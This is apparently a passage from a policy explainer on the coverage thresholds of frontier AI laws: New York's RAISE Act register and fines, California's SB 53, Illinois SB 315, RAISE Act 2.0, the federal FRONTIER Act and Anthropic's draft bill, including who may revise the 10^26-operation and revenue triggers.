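New York's register should settle part of this uncertainty. The state opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the amended act takes effect. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal. In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that the state had just appointed DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

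The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires developers to file a statement with their business names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A subsidiary of a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. The ownership details could help the office check the affiliate rule, although a 5% stake is far from control. The section does not require developers to report compute or revenue, but the office may require further information.

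DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. This duty also begins on 1 January 2027, so the state did not have to release any names when the portal opened. Each company on the list will have accepted that it has passed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The list will omit smaller frontier developers, which have lighter duties and do not register, and any company that wrongly believes it is exempt. SB 53 has no register, so finding out which companies consider themselves covered in California means looking for safety frameworks on their websites.

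A company that should register and doesn't can be charged $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The Attorney General might also seek the act's ordinary penalty of up to $1 million for failing to send the state a required document. Chip Dispatch reported that a state spokesperson declined to say what enforcement would involve.

The clause on daily fines applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The act uses "large" only for developers, so the legislature presumably meant a large frontier developer's model. The clause penalises only a failure to file "as required by this section", and the section requires filings only from large frontier developers. A bank that runs a licensed model on its own servers should therefore not face these fines, although "operates", read literally, might seem to include it.

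## Who can change the thresholds, and what changes are proposed?

Only the two legislatures can change the thresholds in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, and New York's new office may recommend them from 2028. SB 1047 and the July 2025 drafts of SB 53 would have let state officials change the thresholds by regulation. Illinois has since copied both thresholds, while bills in New York and Congress would base the heaviest duties on how much a developer spends.

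| Text | Who could change the trigger without a new law | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled September 2024 | Government Operations Agency, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models | The compute figures, but not the dollar amounts |
| SB 53, July 2025 drafts | Attorney General | The definition of "large developer", within limits |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Nobody | Nothing; the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations |
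| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; the state office may recommend changes in its yearly reports |

### From regulations to recommendations

SB 1047 gave the Government Operations Agency power over two compute thresholds, one for new models and one for fine-tuned models. The bill placed the Board of Frontier Models inside that agency but made the board independent of the Department of Technology, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. A year later, SB 53 assigned the Department of Technology to review the definitions.

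The Attorney General's power in the July drafts of SB 53 was wider in that it covered the whole definition of "large developer". The Attorney General could have lowered the compute figure to cover an efficient model from a leading laboratory, or replaced compute with another measure, as the California Report said lawmakers should be able to do. But the Attorney General could not have extended the definition to less well-resourced developers, such as a small biology firm, or to those far behind the frontier. The California Chamber of Commerce overlooked this limit when it complained that the authority was "unfettered".

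The final bill replaced the Attorney General's power with the Department of Technology's recommendations to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

### Adaptability and certainty

With a fixed threshold, a developer knows before it rents chips whether a planned training run will bring it under the law. If an agency can lower the threshold every year, a run that was below the threshold when it started may be above it by the time it finishes. Investors in a start-up face the same uncertainty over a longer period.

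A fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so legislators will have to update the law "time and time again".

At that rate, a developer could match the ability of a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, using about 5.2 × 10^25 operations in January 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2030. California would have to lower its threshold to those figures to keep covering the same level of ability. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, covering only the models nearest the frontier would require raising the threshold to about 5.7 × 10^26 in January 2027 and 3.7 × 10^28 in January 2030.

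An agency therefore cannot update the threshold on technical evidence alone. Someone has to decide whether the law targets dangerous abilities or the leading companies, and by 2030 those two aims would require thresholds more than 3,000 times apart.

Even if the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, more models will probably exceed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models do so now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of covered companies should grow more slowly, since one company may release several of those models.

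Legislation can correct the drift, but slowly. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. If the Department of Technology recommends a change on 1 January 2027 and the legislature works at the same pace, the new definition would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, by which time the largest training run would have grown fourfold.

### The legal difficulty of delegating a definition

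Courts in California and New York generally let a legislature leave details to an agency if the legislature has made the basic policy choice and given the agency a standard to follow. A coverage trigger is hard to treat as a detail because it determines which companies can face penalties.

In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking restrictions that a state health council had issued under its general authority over public health. The restrictions had exemptions that reflected economic and social concerns, and the court held that weighing those concerns was the legislature's job. An AI regulator that moved a revenue threshold to spare start-ups would be making a similar trade-off.

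A legislature can reduce the risk by specifying the purpose of any update, the factors to consider and the limits of the power. SB 1047 and the July drafts of SB 53 did some of this, so they would have been easier to defend than an open-ended power to redefine "developer". An advisory report avoids the risk because the legislature still makes the change, but there is no sign that California chose a report for this reason. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) explains the choice in terms of opposition to the bill, not the legality of the Attorney General's power.

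### The Department of Technology's review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the department's consultation page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

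The department must take five things into account. Three of them also appeared in the July draft's instructions to the Attorney General: whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The other two are:

- **Comparable thresholds** in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. If federal law adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.
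- **Outside views**, including those of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

SB 53's list omits one of SB 1047's factors, the compute used to train models already identified as dangerous. The department must assess "recent evidence and developments" relevant to the law's purposes, which leaves room for evidence about danger, but its instructions for all three definitions refer to the frontier. For the compute threshold, those instructions point towards raising 10^26 as the largest models grow, even if models just above 10^26 become more dangerous.

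The instruction on "well-resourced" developers could lead to a bigger change. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department could recommend adding a spending test to move it into the upper tier. The simplicity and verifiability factors count against such a test.

The department accepted public comments before 1 June 2026 through an online form with separate boxes for the three definitions. It also planned information sessions on how to submit comments. It had not filed its first report by August 2026, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which lists reports due every January until at least 2039. The legislature does not have to act on the reports.

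### What New York's office may do

The text of the amended RAISE Act does not extend the office's rulemaking authority to the thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine calls that authority "broad", and it is broad over duties. But the New York State Senate's copy puts 10^26 operations and $500 million in the act's definitions, and no clause allows anyone to adjust them. The office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article", and a rule that replaced 10^26 with 10^25 would change a provision instead of implementing it.

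Other parts of the act support this reading. The legislature expressly allowed the office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It also let the office designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow in place of New York's, subject to detailed conditions. If the legislature had wanted the office to change who is covered, it could have included a similar clause. Instead, from January 2028 the office must produce a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any".

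The office can probably interpret terms that the act leaves undefined. It could specify whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, whether "gross revenues" includes a cloud platform's commission, and how large a stake amounts to control of an affiliate. These rules could determine whether a company close to a threshold meets it.

Interpretation would make little difference to a company far from either threshold. A start-up with no sales, for example, could not fall into the upper tier under any reasonable reading of "gross revenues."

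### How the measures of 2026 define coverage

None of the four measures below raises the compute threshold outright, and only Illinois leaves both of California's figures as they are.

| Measure | Status | 10^26 operations | $500 million in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Copied | Copied |
| RAISE Act 2.0, New York | Introduced in late October 2026 | Still limited to frontier models; no new figure reported | Replaced, for the new duties, by $1 billion in spending over three years |
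| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Copied, but an official could raise it | Replaced by combined tests of revenue and spending over three years |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Leaked in October 2026 | Lowered to 10^25, according to a critic | Anthropic's published proposal counts only AI revenue and adds a spending alternative |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of SB 315 repeats California's compute definition, which includes the developer's later fine-tuning, almost word for word. It also counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold. The state's emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

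Crossing the revenue line has greater consequences in Illinois than in California. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. A company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million must therefore pay for an outside audit in Illinois as well as write a safety framework.

Opponents of SB 315 argued that both thresholds would cover more companies than lawmakers intended, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. For example, they said small companies that build on open models would "typically fall into that definition". The text gives little support for this claim, because a frontier developer must train a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and a little fine-tuning does not use that much.

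The opponents also argued that the $500 million threshold would become less relevant as AI companies prosper. But the threshold was meant to identify companies whose sales have grown past that amount in real terms. The objection is stronger when applied to inflation, which can push a company over the threshold without real growth. The same is true in California.

### Spending in place of revenue

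State Senator Gounardes, who sponsored the original RAISE Act, introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 with Assemblymember Jordan Wright. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes the bill's "covered developers" as companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on developing them over three years. These companies would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, and admit state-licensed examiners. The state office could also limit the compute they use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

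According to StateScoop, the aim is to close a potential gap for well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. The spending figure averages about $333 million a year, a third of the annual amount that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027 unless the legislature passes it before the current two-year session ends.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a threshold that combines spending and revenue. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a wider package, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte's discussion draft of that package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 2 June.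 As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of those below it. Amounts cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model.
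- **Large frontier developers** also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit.
- **Very large frontier developers** had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A licensed outside body must continuously assess how well they control catastrophic risk.

The next table applies these tests to four invented companies that have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It assumes that the RAISE Act 2.0 keeps the current definition of a frontier model.

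| Company | SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois | New duties under RAISE Act 2.0 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales; $3 billion spent on AI in three years | Lighter | Covered | Lowest tier |
| $30 million in revenue a year; $1.5 billion spent on AI in three years | Lighter | Covered | Large |
| $2 billion in revenue a year; $300 million spent on AI in three years | Full | Not covered | Lowest tier |
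| $10 billion in revenue a year; $60 billion spent on AI in three years | Full | Covered | Very large |

The RAISE Act 2.0 is meant to cover companies like the one with no sales. The FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue floor would leave that company in the lowest tier however much it spent. The floor is low, since a laboratory could pass it with about $17 million in sales a year. The company with $2 billion in revenue would have lighter duties under the federal bill than under the state laws because AI is a small part of its business.

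The FRONTIER Act would also measure the totals on the first day of every month, rather than once a year as the state laws do. A fast-growing laboratory would move into the higher tier within weeks of crossing the threshold, and would have at least 90 days to publish its framework.

The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule probably contains a drafting mistake. SB 53 counts companies that control a developer directly or indirectly, but the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns its laboratory directly, so neither the parent's revenue nor its spending would count.

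### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. A new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication.

This arrangement gives developers more certainty than SB 1047 did, because a company outside a tier could enter it only through its own growth or a new act of Congress, not through a regulation. It also makes the delegation easier to defend in court, since the official could not impose duties on anyone Congress had not covered.

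But the criteria can call for a change that the official has no power to make. The official must aim to cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. If better algorithms made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, that would be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official could not lower it. SB 1047 had a similar defect in practice because of its $100 million cost test.

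States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets. If the bill passed and overrode them, little state law would remain for the California department to recommend updating.

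### Anthropic's lower compute threshold

Anthropic has gone in the other direction on compute with a draft federal bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that *Politico* published in October 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models and "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he argued that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

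The objection is sound if compute is the only test. On the illustrative chip, at the prices estimated for late 2026, 10^25 operations cost only about $6 million. But Anthropic's published 2026 proposal also has a test of AI revenue or research spending. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft translates its existing policy framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft has a similar test, almost every start-up would be exempt. The lower threshold would mainly affect rich developers whose largest models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

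Safety advocates attacked the draft for other reasons. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft would override the state laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then make the rules stronger. Cimino has since said that Anthropic will revise the language on state laws.
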